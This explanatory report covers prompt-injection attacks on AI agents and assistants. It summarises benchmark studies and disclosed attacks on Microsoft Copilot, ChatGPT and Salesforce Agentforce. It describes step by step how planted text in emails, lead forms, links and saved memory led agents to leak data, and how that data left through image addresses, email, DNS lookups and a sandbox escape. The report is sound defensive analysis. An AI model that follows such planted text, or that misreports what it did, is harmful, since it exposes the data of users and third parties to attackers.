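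The scenarios exploit gaps in the user's request. In one, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record in Salesforce and email a summary to the person in charge of the account. The attacker has edited a note in the record so that it appears to document a new address for such summaries. The agent reads the note and emails the summary to the attacker. Because the user never specified an address, the agent has done the task it was given, using permissions it was supposed to have.

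In each of 215 scenarios, one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the planted text and had up to five attempts, with feedback after each failure. Haiku also judged the results. An independent check with GPT-5.4 agreed with it on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of 178 cases. These are the results for eight models without any extra filter:

| Model running the agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
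| GPT-5.4 family (three models) | 63.7–72.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 (three models) | 78.6–81.4% |

These rates are much too high to describe a typical request. Dingeto and Leeney began with 1,731 draft scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded. They also counted partial successes in the final results. They therefore treat the rates as an upper bound and put more weight on the ranking. The selection biases the ranking against Haiku, but it cannot explain why the Gemini models did just as badly, or why most of the others did twice as badly as Sonnet 4.6.

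Two kinds of attack succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time against each of the eight models. The attacker tried to make the agent change something beyond the requested field or use an unrelated tool, but the user had set an explicit limit, such as telling the agent to update only the description. Precise requests therefore seem to give real protection, at least against this attacker. Pennick's clerks could learn to write them, but when an agent answers mail overnight without a clerk, its standing instructions would have to set the limits in advance for every kind of email.

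Another 50 scenarios tested attacks in which the agent read the planted text in one product and did the damage in another. Attacks on Haiku succeeded in 68.0% of them, compared with 79.5% on the main set. The two sets used different scenarios, so the gap may have nothing to do with crossing between products. The separation between products gave little protection when an agent could work in both.

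Splitting the work among several agents is supposed to restore some of that protection. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a common arrangement in which a coordinating agent divides each request among specialists. One specialist looked up answers in a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for users authorized to see it, so an unauthorized attacker could not get the numbers by asking for them.

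The attacker instead planted text in the public table. The database agent read that text when someone with full access asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in. In a successful attack, it then fetched the private numbers and passed them to the coordinator with a request to send them on, and the email agent sent them to the attacker. The access check worked correctly but didn't stop the attack, because the person asking was entitled to see the numbers. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the mistake spread across the database agent, the coordinator and the email agent.

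Naik and colleagues ran the experiment 3,000 times on each of five models, with ten runs for every combination of ten attacks, two versions of each attack, five questions and three database sizes. When the attacker did not know the database's layout, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20 and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked only when the attacker knew the layout, and then about once in 500 questions on the smallest database. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them by email. All five models date from 2025, and current models probably leak less often.

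A weak specialist could cause leaks even when the coordinator was resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4 coordinating and GPT-4.1 mini handling the database, the numbers leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude received what looked like an ordinary message from another agent. When the models swapped roles, leaks were rare or absent. A firm should therefore put its most resistant model where outside text comes in, even if a cheaper model could do the job there.

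Claude Sonnet 4 also resisted the attack less well when it did not involve email. In a version without the email agent, the attacker's text contained an instruction to copy the private data into the public table. Claude followed it about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular. A list of channels through which data can leak should therefore include any internal place that less trusted people can read.

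Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that each person asks one question a day, that all 100 can open the private data, and that every question brings up the planted text. Five days would then bring 500 such questions and a 63% chance of at least one leak. At Pennick, only the owner and the bookkeeper can open the folder of bank details. If each asked one such question every working day, they would take 250 working days, or about a year, to reach the same 63% chance. Limiting who can see sensitive data slows this attack but doesn't prevent it.

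### Forged details in place of orders

The attacks so far depend on a model doing what planted text requests, but outside data can also affect an agent without requesting anything. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) described how such data could end up in the details of a tool call or in the agent's answer. Choi and colleagues developed this into a working attack, which they call Agent Data Injection.

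They divide what an agent reads into three parts. The instructions, *I*, come from the developer and the user. Trusted data, *T*, comes from the tool itself, such as the sender's address that a mail system attaches to a message. Untrusted data, *U*, is whatever outsiders can write, such as the body of the message. An attacker can only add text *A* to the untrusted part. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model reacts as if *A* belonged to *I*. In Agent Data Injection, it reacts as if *A* belonged to *T*:

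Model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ Model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

A Pennick clerk might ask the agent whether the owner has approved a large refund, after a customer has sent an email laid out to look like two, the second apparently from the owner. The mail system records a single message and its sender. An ordinary program would also treat it as one message, because it follows exact rules to find where a message ends. The language model relies on what the text looks like, so in doing what the clerk asked, it may use the false information and report that the owner has approved the refund.

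Choi and colleagues first measured how easily models make this mistake when they only have to read. They gave six models 157 cases based on calendars, cloud drives, emails, web pages and similar material, with questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the forged detail in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases for structured records like emails, and in 33.3% to 100% of cases for web pages. Complete forged records succeeded much more often than loose false details, which succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0% of cases. With GPT-5.2, even forged records in a variety of wrong layouts succeeded in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases. Precision mattered more on web pages, where inexact imitations succeeded in 20.0% to 53.3% of cases and exact ones in all of them.

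Next they added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. The agent acted on the forged details in 49.1% of the attacks, whereas the same model followed 0.2% of the planted instructions. Training a model to ignore instructions in an email evidently does not train it to question whether the email is genuine. A filter built to spot injected instructions caught none of the forgeries, and most of the other defences did little better.

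The attacker has to know roughly how the agent receives its data, which Choi and colleagues consider easy to find out, and the attacker's goal must be one that a false detail can achieve. The attack works best when the user has already asked for a decision, such as an approval or a price comparison, that depends on that kind of detail.

Human approval is also less useful against forged details than against planted instructions. Choi and colleagues showed this with three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which ask the user before they accept outside changes to a program. The forgery made it look as though the agent had already inspected the changes and found them harmless, and the agents cited that inspection when they asked for approval. A developer who opened the changes would have seen the problem, but developers use the agent to avoid that work. Pennick's bookkeeper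 would be in the same position when approving a refund based on the agent's summary, and would do better to see the order and the original email.

### Text that waits in memory

A forged detail can do more harm if the agent saves it. Many agents keep notes about past work, so what one visitor writes may affect another person's task weeks later. Pennick's agent, for example, saved the fraudster's account number and later used it for a refund.

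Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, tested how often such delayed attacks succeed. They built agents for online shopping, travel and finance, each with 14 tools, a memory and a folder of files. In each test, the attacker first gave the agent a request containing the harmful content. The researchers then ended the session and deleted the conversation, keeping only what the agent had saved. Next, they started a new session with an honest request from a different task. They ran 486 cases on five models, three times each.

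The attack has to pass through three stages, so its overall success rate is a product:

success = (share saved) × (share of those read again later) × (share of those that change the outcome).

For GLM-5.1 in online shopping, this was 37.0% × 93.3% × 100%, or just under 35%. By contrast, the small model Llama 3.1 8B saved the harmful content 96.3% of the time but usually did not act on it later, so its overall rate was 28.4%. Across all models and settings, 41.9% of attacks succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most vulnerable, with 73.6% of attacks succeeding in finance.

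The two models need different defenses. GLM-5.1 saved the content in 37% to 57% of cases, depending on the setting, but acted on at least 78% of what it had saved and reread. A firm using it should therefore guard what goes into memory. Llama saved at least 85% in every setting but acted on much less of it, so a firm using Llama might do more good by checking its later actions.

What the attacker wanted made an even bigger difference:

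| Aim of the saved text | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Give the agent a false fact | 73.6% |
| Change what the agent does with its tools | 35.5% |
| Change which option the agent prefers | 6.8% |

False facts, such as a wrong bank account number, are the easiest kind of information to plant because the agent has no reason to reject them. They are probably also the most expensive kind for a firm that pays refunds. The criteria in a user's new request, such as the lowest price, usually override a saved preference.

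Where the agent stored the text also affected the outcome. Some notes load automatically at the start of every session, and the agent always read harmful text that it had saved there. When it had to search its memory to find the text, it read it only about half the time, and it usually missed the text because it didn't search. Keeping outside content from being saved in the notes that load automatically would close the most reliable route. Four common filters detected few of the attacks, either when the text first arrived or when it resurfaced.

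In this experiment, the attacker talked to the agent in the first session, as a customer would with a shop's chatbot. Pennick's fraudster would send an email instead. The stages after the agent saves something would be much the same, but an agent may be more or less likely to save something from an email than from a conversation.

### Simply asking for confidential data

An outsider may be able to get confidential data just by asking if the agent can't tell who is allowed to see it. In 2025 Salesforce's research division tested this with CRMArena-Pro, a simulated customer database with 19 kinds of sales and service work. Some requests were for information the agent should have withheld, such as another customer's details or internal company data. Nothing in the database was planted to mislead the agent. The researchers found that the models had almost no awareness of confidentiality on their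 own. Telling the models to protect confidential data made them refuse more of these requests, but also made them worse at their ordinary work.

The same agents completed about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and about 35% of those that required a conversation. Those figures are dated, because models have become much better at long tasks. It is harder to infer from capability scores how the confidentiality result would change, because a more capable model that cannot tell who is asking can retrieve data that person should not see, and do so faster.

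*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case with a more realistic office system. An administrator gave the agent a client's contract details in a private conversation. An ordinary member of a shared group chat then tried to get the agent to post them there. The study also set out to find how much the usual simulations leave out.

### What a simulated firm leaves out

Most of the environments described above were built for testing, and their designers decided which tools the agent had, what the attacker could write and what counted as success. Zhou and colleagues instead took ten open-source agent applications that other developers had made for practical use, including an email manager, an online shop and a banking assistant. An attack had to come in through an interface the application already offered and get through its existing permissions and procedures.

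In the shop, for example, the attacker is an outside seller who wants the buyer's agent to email them the customer's account and order information. A program then checks the outgoing mail for real customer data, because an agent may report sending something when it hasn't, or send something without mentioning it.

Zhou and colleagues used the applications to test four automated attack services of the kind that firms use to find weaknesses in their own agents. Each service succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of its attempts, and together they broke 18 of the 46 scenarios. The researchers point out that failed tests cannot establish whether the other 28 are secure or the services were too weak to break them, so a clean report from such a service does not prove that a firm's agent is safe.

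Even these applications were copies with invented data. An imitation of Gmail replaced the real service, and share trades went to a simulated market. Pennick's permissions would differ from those in any of the tests. An agent without permission to send mail outside the firm is safe from many of the AgentRedBench attacks, whichever model it uses, but a token set up in a hurry could permit more than any researcher included.

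The tests also mostly leave out real filters. An email to Pennick passes through a spam filter before the agent sees it, and the agent's supplier may add other checks. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a test without them exaggerates the danger to a customer who has them. Naik and colleagues don't cover how the attacker gets text into the database, since that would depend on the firm. At Pennick, the attacker could do it by filling in the contact form.

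Models may also behave differently in a test. In discussing the limits of its alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and cautions that finding no failures does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings. Those tests were not specifically about prompt injection, but a model that recognises an imitation mailbox could be more careful there than in Pennick's real one.

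Most importantly, researchers supply the attacker in a simulation. Contest participants wanted to win, and the attacking models attacked because researchers told them to. A real thief has to choose Pennick over other targets, find a way to turn access into money and accept some risk of being caught. If each hostile email has a 3.77% chance of success, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, then receiving one a year gives Pennick a 3.77% chance of a successful attack that year. Receiving one a week raises the chance to about 86%, assuming independent attempts. The experiments measure the success rate per attempt with increasing care, but they don't measure how many such emails a tile wholesaler should expect.

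## Demonstrated attacks on email and document assistants

Security researchers attack commercial products directly, normally in accounts they control, because a simulated mailbox cannot show whether an attack would work with all of a product's safeguards switched on. If an attack works, they report it privately to the maker and publish the details after the maker has fixed the flaw. Most of the flaws below have a CVE number, which identifies each one's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. These reports show that an attack path existed in a product firms were already using, but they provide little evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

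### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that person's mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and gives the model whatever looks relevant. Outsiders cannot talk to Copilot, but in January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steer it by sending an email. They told Microsoft at the time and held back the details until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), published on June 11.

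The finders called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives their own account of it. The attack had four steps, and each used a permission that somebody had granted for good reasons:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Any sender's address will do, because a mailbox accepts messages from strangers.
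2. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot has permission to read the employee's mail, and its search brings up the attacker's email along with genuine material. The employee never has to open the email.
3. The model follows the text in the email and picks out the most sensitive information in front of it. Some of that information comes from files, sites and chats, which Copilot may also read on the employee's behalf.
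4. Copilot writes an answer that includes the web address of an image, with the stolen information inside the address. The browser may load images for Copilot's page, so it requests this one automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards, including a filter for planted instructions and restrictions on outside links and images.

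None of the four steps needed permission to send anything, so a read-only assistant would have been just as exposed if it could display images. If Pennick's owner connected such an assistant with only read scopes, she would see nothing on the consent screen to indicate that data could leave through it. Willison recognised both the lethal trifecta in EchoLeak and a method of theft already familiar from a dozen other products.

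Aim's researchers reduced what the victim had to do in stages. Their first version required the employee to click a link in Copilot's answer. Using an image instead of a link removed the click, but one image version worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. The final version required neither, though the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. "Zero-click" therefore means no action beyond ordinary use. An email about one subject matches few questions, so the researchers wrote one that covered many subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics but gives no percentage, so EchoLeak cannot be compared with the success rates measured in AgentDojo.

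EchoLeak could take only what was in the model's context during that conversation: the earlier chat, the material Copilot had just retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The loss would therefore have depended on who was asking and about what. A finance director's question about a planned takeover could have exposed the plan, while a question about parental leave might have exposed very little.

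Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. He compares this to a low-privilege program using a more privileged one to reach protected files, which is what happened with Hardy's compiler. One remedy would be to track where each piece of text came from and limit what it can affect. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the attack, recommends access control of this kind, along with stricter filters and tighter rules on what the browser may load. At Pennick, the rule would have to let the assistant retrieve a customer's own order in response to their email, but nobody else's.

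Ravia knew of no administrator setting or change in user behaviour that would have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw for everyone and, according to Ravia, confirmed that it had affected no customers.

### SearchLeak and the one-click link

A year later, the data-security company Varonis extracted data from the same product through Copilot's enterprise search page (CVE-2026-42824), an attack described in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026). A link to that page can contain a search query, which is already filled in when the page opens. Copilot treated the text in the link as instructions and carried them out as soon as the victim clicked. It searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The browser passed the address to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Bing's request for the image delivered the data to the attacker. Like EchoLeak, the attack got past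 Microsoft's safeguards on what an answer may contain.

SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, but it gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak did. An EchoLeak attacker had to wait for the user to ask a suitable question and take whatever Copilot had retrieved, while a SearchLeak attacker wrote the question and could choose when to send it. This control was useful for stealing the one-time codes that many services email to people who are logging in. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes. A thief who already had a victim's password for another service could request a code, send the link and hope the victim clicked before the code expired. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it.

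Taler's published demonstration extracted the subject line of an email, which in the example contained a security code. Varonis also lists salary files, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the things an attacker could have taken. That is a reasonable inference from what Copilot could search on the user's behalf, but it goes beyond what Taler demonstrated.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale. On CVSS, the common ten-point scale, it scored 6.5, a medium rating, because the victim had to click, whereas EchoLeak scored 9.3. Neither scale measures how likely an attack is. Pennick's clerks open links from strangers all day, so the need for a click would protect them less than the gap between the two CVSS scores suggests.

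Two of the three flaws behind SearchLeak were ordinary web bugs of well-known kinds. Taler argues that they became exploitable because the model would put attacker-chosen content into its answer. The attack needed all three flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack. Conventional web security can therefore give firms some protection even if nobody solves prompt injection.

### ReLeak and three ways out

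On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, which is Aim's former research team under a new name, Cato Networks having bought Aim in September 2025. All three attacks began as EchoLeak had, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) points out that the email could sit unread in the inbox until then. The attacks differed in how the data left, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes:

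- **Images.** Copilot put the data into an image's address, and Bing's request for the image passed it to the attacker.
- **Files.** Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document that contained a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing later opened the file, and the data left the organisation.
- **Code.** Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that Microsoft had meant to keep off the network. Cato's researchers got past that restriction, and the program sent the data straight to an outside server.

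The file route is probably the hardest for an employee to notice, because the theft happens after the conversation, when a Microsoft service handles a document that looks like normal work. The code route was the most direct, and Microsoft rated it critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the code route on September 17, four to seven weeks after the report. It fixed the file route on November 11 and the image route on November 15, both 12 to 16 weeks after the report. Customers did not need to install anything.

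These routes all began as useful features. People want charts, finished spreadsheets and quick calculations, but each ability gave Copilot another way to trigger a request to the outside world. In the earlier count, displaying images raised the number of possible theft paths at Pennick from 16 to 24. If the supplier then added file writing and a code tool with the same flaws, there would be five outward channels and 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 paths, even though Pennick had connected no new systems and might not have seen a new consent screen.

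Other researchers found more ways for attacks to reach outside Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws, since patched, that let attackers send data out through Copilot's preview of web content. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reported that the research group Rubrik Zero Labs had used one Word document to escape Copilot's sandbox and get into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

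EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all sent data out through images, and the last two both went through Bing. Cato reported ReLeak's image route less than three months after Microsoft had assigned SearchLeak a CVE number. Microsoft had evidently fixed the route that Varonis found in SearchLeak without blocking similar ones. Faisal quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That judgement is fair for planted instructions, which still got past Microsoft's filter in all three attacks, though Microsoft did fix every route for sending data out that the researchers reported.

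Such flaws are also becoming easier to find. According to Nexo Causal, Cato used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine the attacks.

### A consumer assistant with connected accounts

Microsoft also makes a consumer version of Copilot that can connect to accounts from other companies. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a one-click attack on it (CVE-2026-24301). When a victim clicked a link to the real Copilot site, Copilot started a request that the attacker had written. It could then search the victim's Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive, and send the results out by opening a web address that contained them. Copilot normally opens web pages to summarise them. In one test, it retrieved an email with a password in plain text.

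Google's systems worked correctly, since the victim had given Copilot an OAuth token for Gmail and Copilot used it within its scopes. The damage depended on how many tokens Copilot held. As TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains, without connected accounts the researchers could only take what the victim had shared with Copilot in conversation. Once a mailbox was connected, the same link could also expose years of other people's messages.

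CoSnitch included a second attack that began with a web page instead of a link. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise a page with planted text, the text could add an instruction to Copilot's memory, which carries over to every later conversation. Changing the password or signing out everywhere did not remove the instruction. Varonis explains that users can delete it in their settings, although it also writes that the instruction persists "forever". Few people are likely to check those settings. Xie and colleagues had tested such delayed attacks in simulations, and CoSnitch showed one way an outsider could write to the memory of a commercial product.

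The researchers discovered the link method by asking Copilot about itself. Whenever a response gave a reason why something was impossible, they asked about that reason, until a response described an undocumented feature of Copilot's web address. Many companies treat the secrecy of their products' technical details as a modest extra layer of protection, and an assistant that reveals those details can weaken it.

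Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack by Varonis on the same consumer product, took from August 2025 to January 2026 to fix. Varonis presents CoSnitch as a way to steal data from enterprises, while ThreatCluster's *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities* reports Microsoft's position that enterprise customers were unaffected. These claims can both be true at a small firm where staff use personal Copilot accounts for work. If a Pennick clerk had linked the sales mailbox to a personal account to save time, the firm's mail would have been exposed even though the firm had never bought Copilot.

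### ChatGPT's connectors

These researchers have focused most on Microsoft, but other assistants have had similar flaws. In August 2025, security researchers showed that a single poisoned document could make ChatGPT take data from a linked service such as Google Drive, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025). Varonis has also found a one-click leak, called RovoBlast, in Atlassian's assistant, which can reach Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 as well as Atlassian's own products.

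The security company Radware found two attacks on ChatGPT in succession. ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, an agent that gathers material from many sources and writes a report. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes how an email containing text too faint or small for a person to notice could make the agent extract data from a connected Gmail inbox. Radware reported ShadowLeak on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August.

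ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's own servers, whereas in EchoLeak the victim's browser had made the request that carried it. Radware told Ynetnews that the attack left no visible signs on the victim's network or devices (*Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*). A firm that inspected all traffic from its office would not have seen the data leave. Its defence depended on OpenAI and on its own decision whether to connect the mailbox.

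OpenAI confirmed on September 3 that it had resolved ShadowLeak. That same month, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a successor, ZombieAgent, which got past the existing protections. Radware's *ZombieAgent* lists Gmail, Outlook, Teams, Google Drive, Jira and GitHub among the services ChatGPT could connect to, and notes that ChatGPT's memory was on by default. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes several versions of the attack. Some needed one click and others none, one persisted across conversations, and one could spread from victim to victim. OpenAI patched the flaws on December 16, and Radware published on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

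Both makers fixed an attack that began with an email, and in each case the same researchers then found another that also began with an email. Because the makers run these services centrally, each fix reached every customer at once. A firm that builds its own agent from separate connectors doesn't get these automatic fixes, and may have no outside researchers looking for flaws in it.

### The attacks compared

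Times to fix run from the finder's report to the patch.

| Attack | Entry | Data reached | Way out | User action needed | Time to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Mail, files, sites and chats that Copilot had retrieved; earlier conversation | Image request | An ordinary question | About 5 months at most | None, according to Microsoft |
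| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Gmail | Request from OpenAI's servers | Ordinary use of the agent | About 7 weeks | No confirmed case |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Planted text in connected services | Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and others | Web request | None or one click, depending on the version | About 3 months | Claimed, but no confirmed case |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Mail, calendar and indexed files | Image request through Bing | One click | Report date not published | None, according to Microsoft |
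| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Link; web page for the memory attack | Gmail, Google Drive, calendar, OneDrive and chat history | Opening a web address | One click, or asking for a summary | About 8 months | None seen by Varonis |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Confidential mail and other work data | Images, saved files or code | An ordinary question | 4–7 weeks for code, 12–16 for files and images | None known to Cato |

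The attacks differ more in how the data got out than in how the attacker got in or what data was exposed. In every row, the assistant had legitimate access to the data, and the attacker needed no password or stolen token. The times to fix understate how long customers were exposed, because each flaw existed for an unknown period before anyone reported it.

### What a repaired flaw proves

A maker that assigns a CVE number and ships a fix has confirmed that outsiders could get data out. This makes a demonstration on a live product stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a simulation, since nobody can blame the result on missing filters or unrealistic tools. But it is weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom say how many attempts failed. A firm therefore cannot work out from EchoLeak or ReLeak how likely the next hostile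 email is to succeed.

A demonstration also does not show that anyone else has used the flaw, and news reports often do not clearly distinguish demonstrations from real attacks. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ReLeak as a "campaign" to steal data from victims. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) correctly presents it as research with no known use in real attacks.

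Databases of AI incidents can blur the difference between demonstrated attacks and actual breaches. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, records SearchLeak as having directly caused harm, although Microsoft found no malicious use. Another AI-generated entry, the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that thefts "had already occurred" but identifies no victim in its summary. Counting such entries as breaches will overestimate how often criminals have succeeded this way.

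"No known exploitation" does not prove that nothing happened. Varonis and Cato do not run Copilot and can report only what they have come across. Some of these attacks would also have left little evidence for the victim to find. Varonis writes that the change to Copilot's memory produced no log entry that security tools would flag, and ShadowLeak ran entirely on OpenAI's machines. According to Nexo Causal, an investigator reconstructing a ReLeak theft would have to match an outside email with an employee's request to Copilot and an outgoing web request. Few firms of Pennick's size keep all three records, let alone compare them.

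Microsoft's assurances about EchoLeak and SearchLeak are more credible because Microsoft can examine its own servers. But it also has a reputation to protect, and Ravia repeats the assurance about EchoLeak without explaining how Microsoft checked. The evidence is consistent with either nobody having used these flaws or a few careful thieves having done so.

The security firms that found these flaws also have commercial interests. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's protective software, and Varonis ends its report on CoSnitch by offering a product demonstration. Radware (2026), which sells application security, warned when announcing ZombieAgent that it could fuel a "growing, automated, worm-like attack campaign inside organizations". The makers acknowledged the flaws by fixing them, but the fixes did not confirm the reports' predictions or their lists of what could have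 been stolen, which are also the parts that do the most to sell a product.

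## Demonstrated attacks on customer and cloud systems

Firms cannot stop strangers from emailing them, and they actively invite strangers to write to their customer systems through sales forms, support tickets and website chat. An agent that reads the messages from Pennick's contact form may also be able to open every other customer's record.

Since mid-2025, researchers have used this kind of entry to attack products from Salesforce, Microsoft and several other companies. In most of the attacks, the model followed text from an outsider, and the agent's permissions or the ordinary software around it let the attacker reach valuable data. The second fault deserves as much attention as the first, because a firm can often narrow an agent's permissions itself but has to wait for someone else to improve the model.

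### ForcedLeak: a sales form and a lapsed domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each completed website form into a lead, a record of a possible customer. In July 2025 Noma Labs, the research team at Noma Security, found that a single lead could make Agentforce reveal other people's details. The Hacker News (2025) reports a CVSS score of 9.4 for the flaw, just above EchoLeak's 9.3.

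Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, describes an attack that starts when the attacker fills in the public form. The name, company and email fields accept 40 to 80 characters each, but the description field accepts 42,000, which leaves ample room for instructions. Salesforce stored the text with the rest of the lead, where it had no effect until an employee asked the agent to look at that lead and answer the person's questions. A Pennick clerk might make such a request twenty times a day. The agent treated the description as part of its task and looked up the email addresses of the leads in the database. It then put the addresses into the web address of an image, which sent them to Noma's server, as in EchoLeak.

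Salesforce had tried to prevent that last step by allowing its pages to load images only from approved domains. But one of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

The first fault was that the model acted on the description at all. Noma had earlier asked the agent a question about mixing colours, and concluded from its answer that nothing kept the agent to its subject. That was weak evidence, since a harmless assistant might answer too, but the completed attack confirmed it. The other two faults were more ordinary. Somebody had let a trusted domain lapse, and the agent could search every lead when the employee had asked about only one. If the agent had been able to open only that lead's record, the attacker would have received only the details they had typed in themselves.

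Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, it had fixes in place by September 8, six weeks after Noma's report. It secured the expired domain again and stopped Agentforce from sending output to web addresses that were not on a trusted list. These fixes blocked the route for sending data out, but they did not address prompt injection itself, which a Salesforce spokesperson called "a complex and evolving area". The model could still mistake a customer's message for a task. Willison's *ForcedLeak* classed the attack as a standard case of the lethal trifecta.

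Noma also advised firms to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, which was sensible because planted text can sit in a database for months before anyone asks an agent about it. The report's list of what an attacker might have taken, which includes internal communications and years of customer history, is less certain. The published demonstration took the leads' email addresses, and anything more would depend on what each firm let its agent open.

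### The same form with other ways out

In April 2026, Capsule Security published PipeLeak, another attack on Agentforce that started with a lead form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how an employee asked the agent to review the lead, and the agent followed instructions in its text. This time the agent sent the data out by email, with a tool it was allowed to use. The attack could take many leads' records at once. Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak restricted web addresses, so it did not apply to email.

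Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific", because customers could already require a person to confirm the agent's actions. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent and that the real problem was an unsafe default. Claw Times then reported that Salesforce had fixed the specific scenario and turned on human confirmation by default for actions that send email.

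With that setting on, a clerk faced with PipeLeak could have noticed that an email was going to an unknown address and contained a list of other customers.

Checking outgoing email does not stop data from leaving by another route. In September 2026 Zenity Labs, the security company Zenity's research team, published a set of Agentforce flaws called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the flaws let customer data out through DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. Looking up a name can send it to a server run by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns a web name can receive data added to it. The attacker again got in through Web-to-Lead, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), and could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in a firm's Slack. Employees have good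 reason to trust a message from their own company's agent, so the phishing could do harm even if no data had leaked.

Salesforce fixed SalesBleed as well. Within a year, researchers had taken data from Agentforce through an image, an email and a name lookup. Each attack started from a form that anyone could fill in. All of them would have exposed little data if the agent could read only the lead it was working on.

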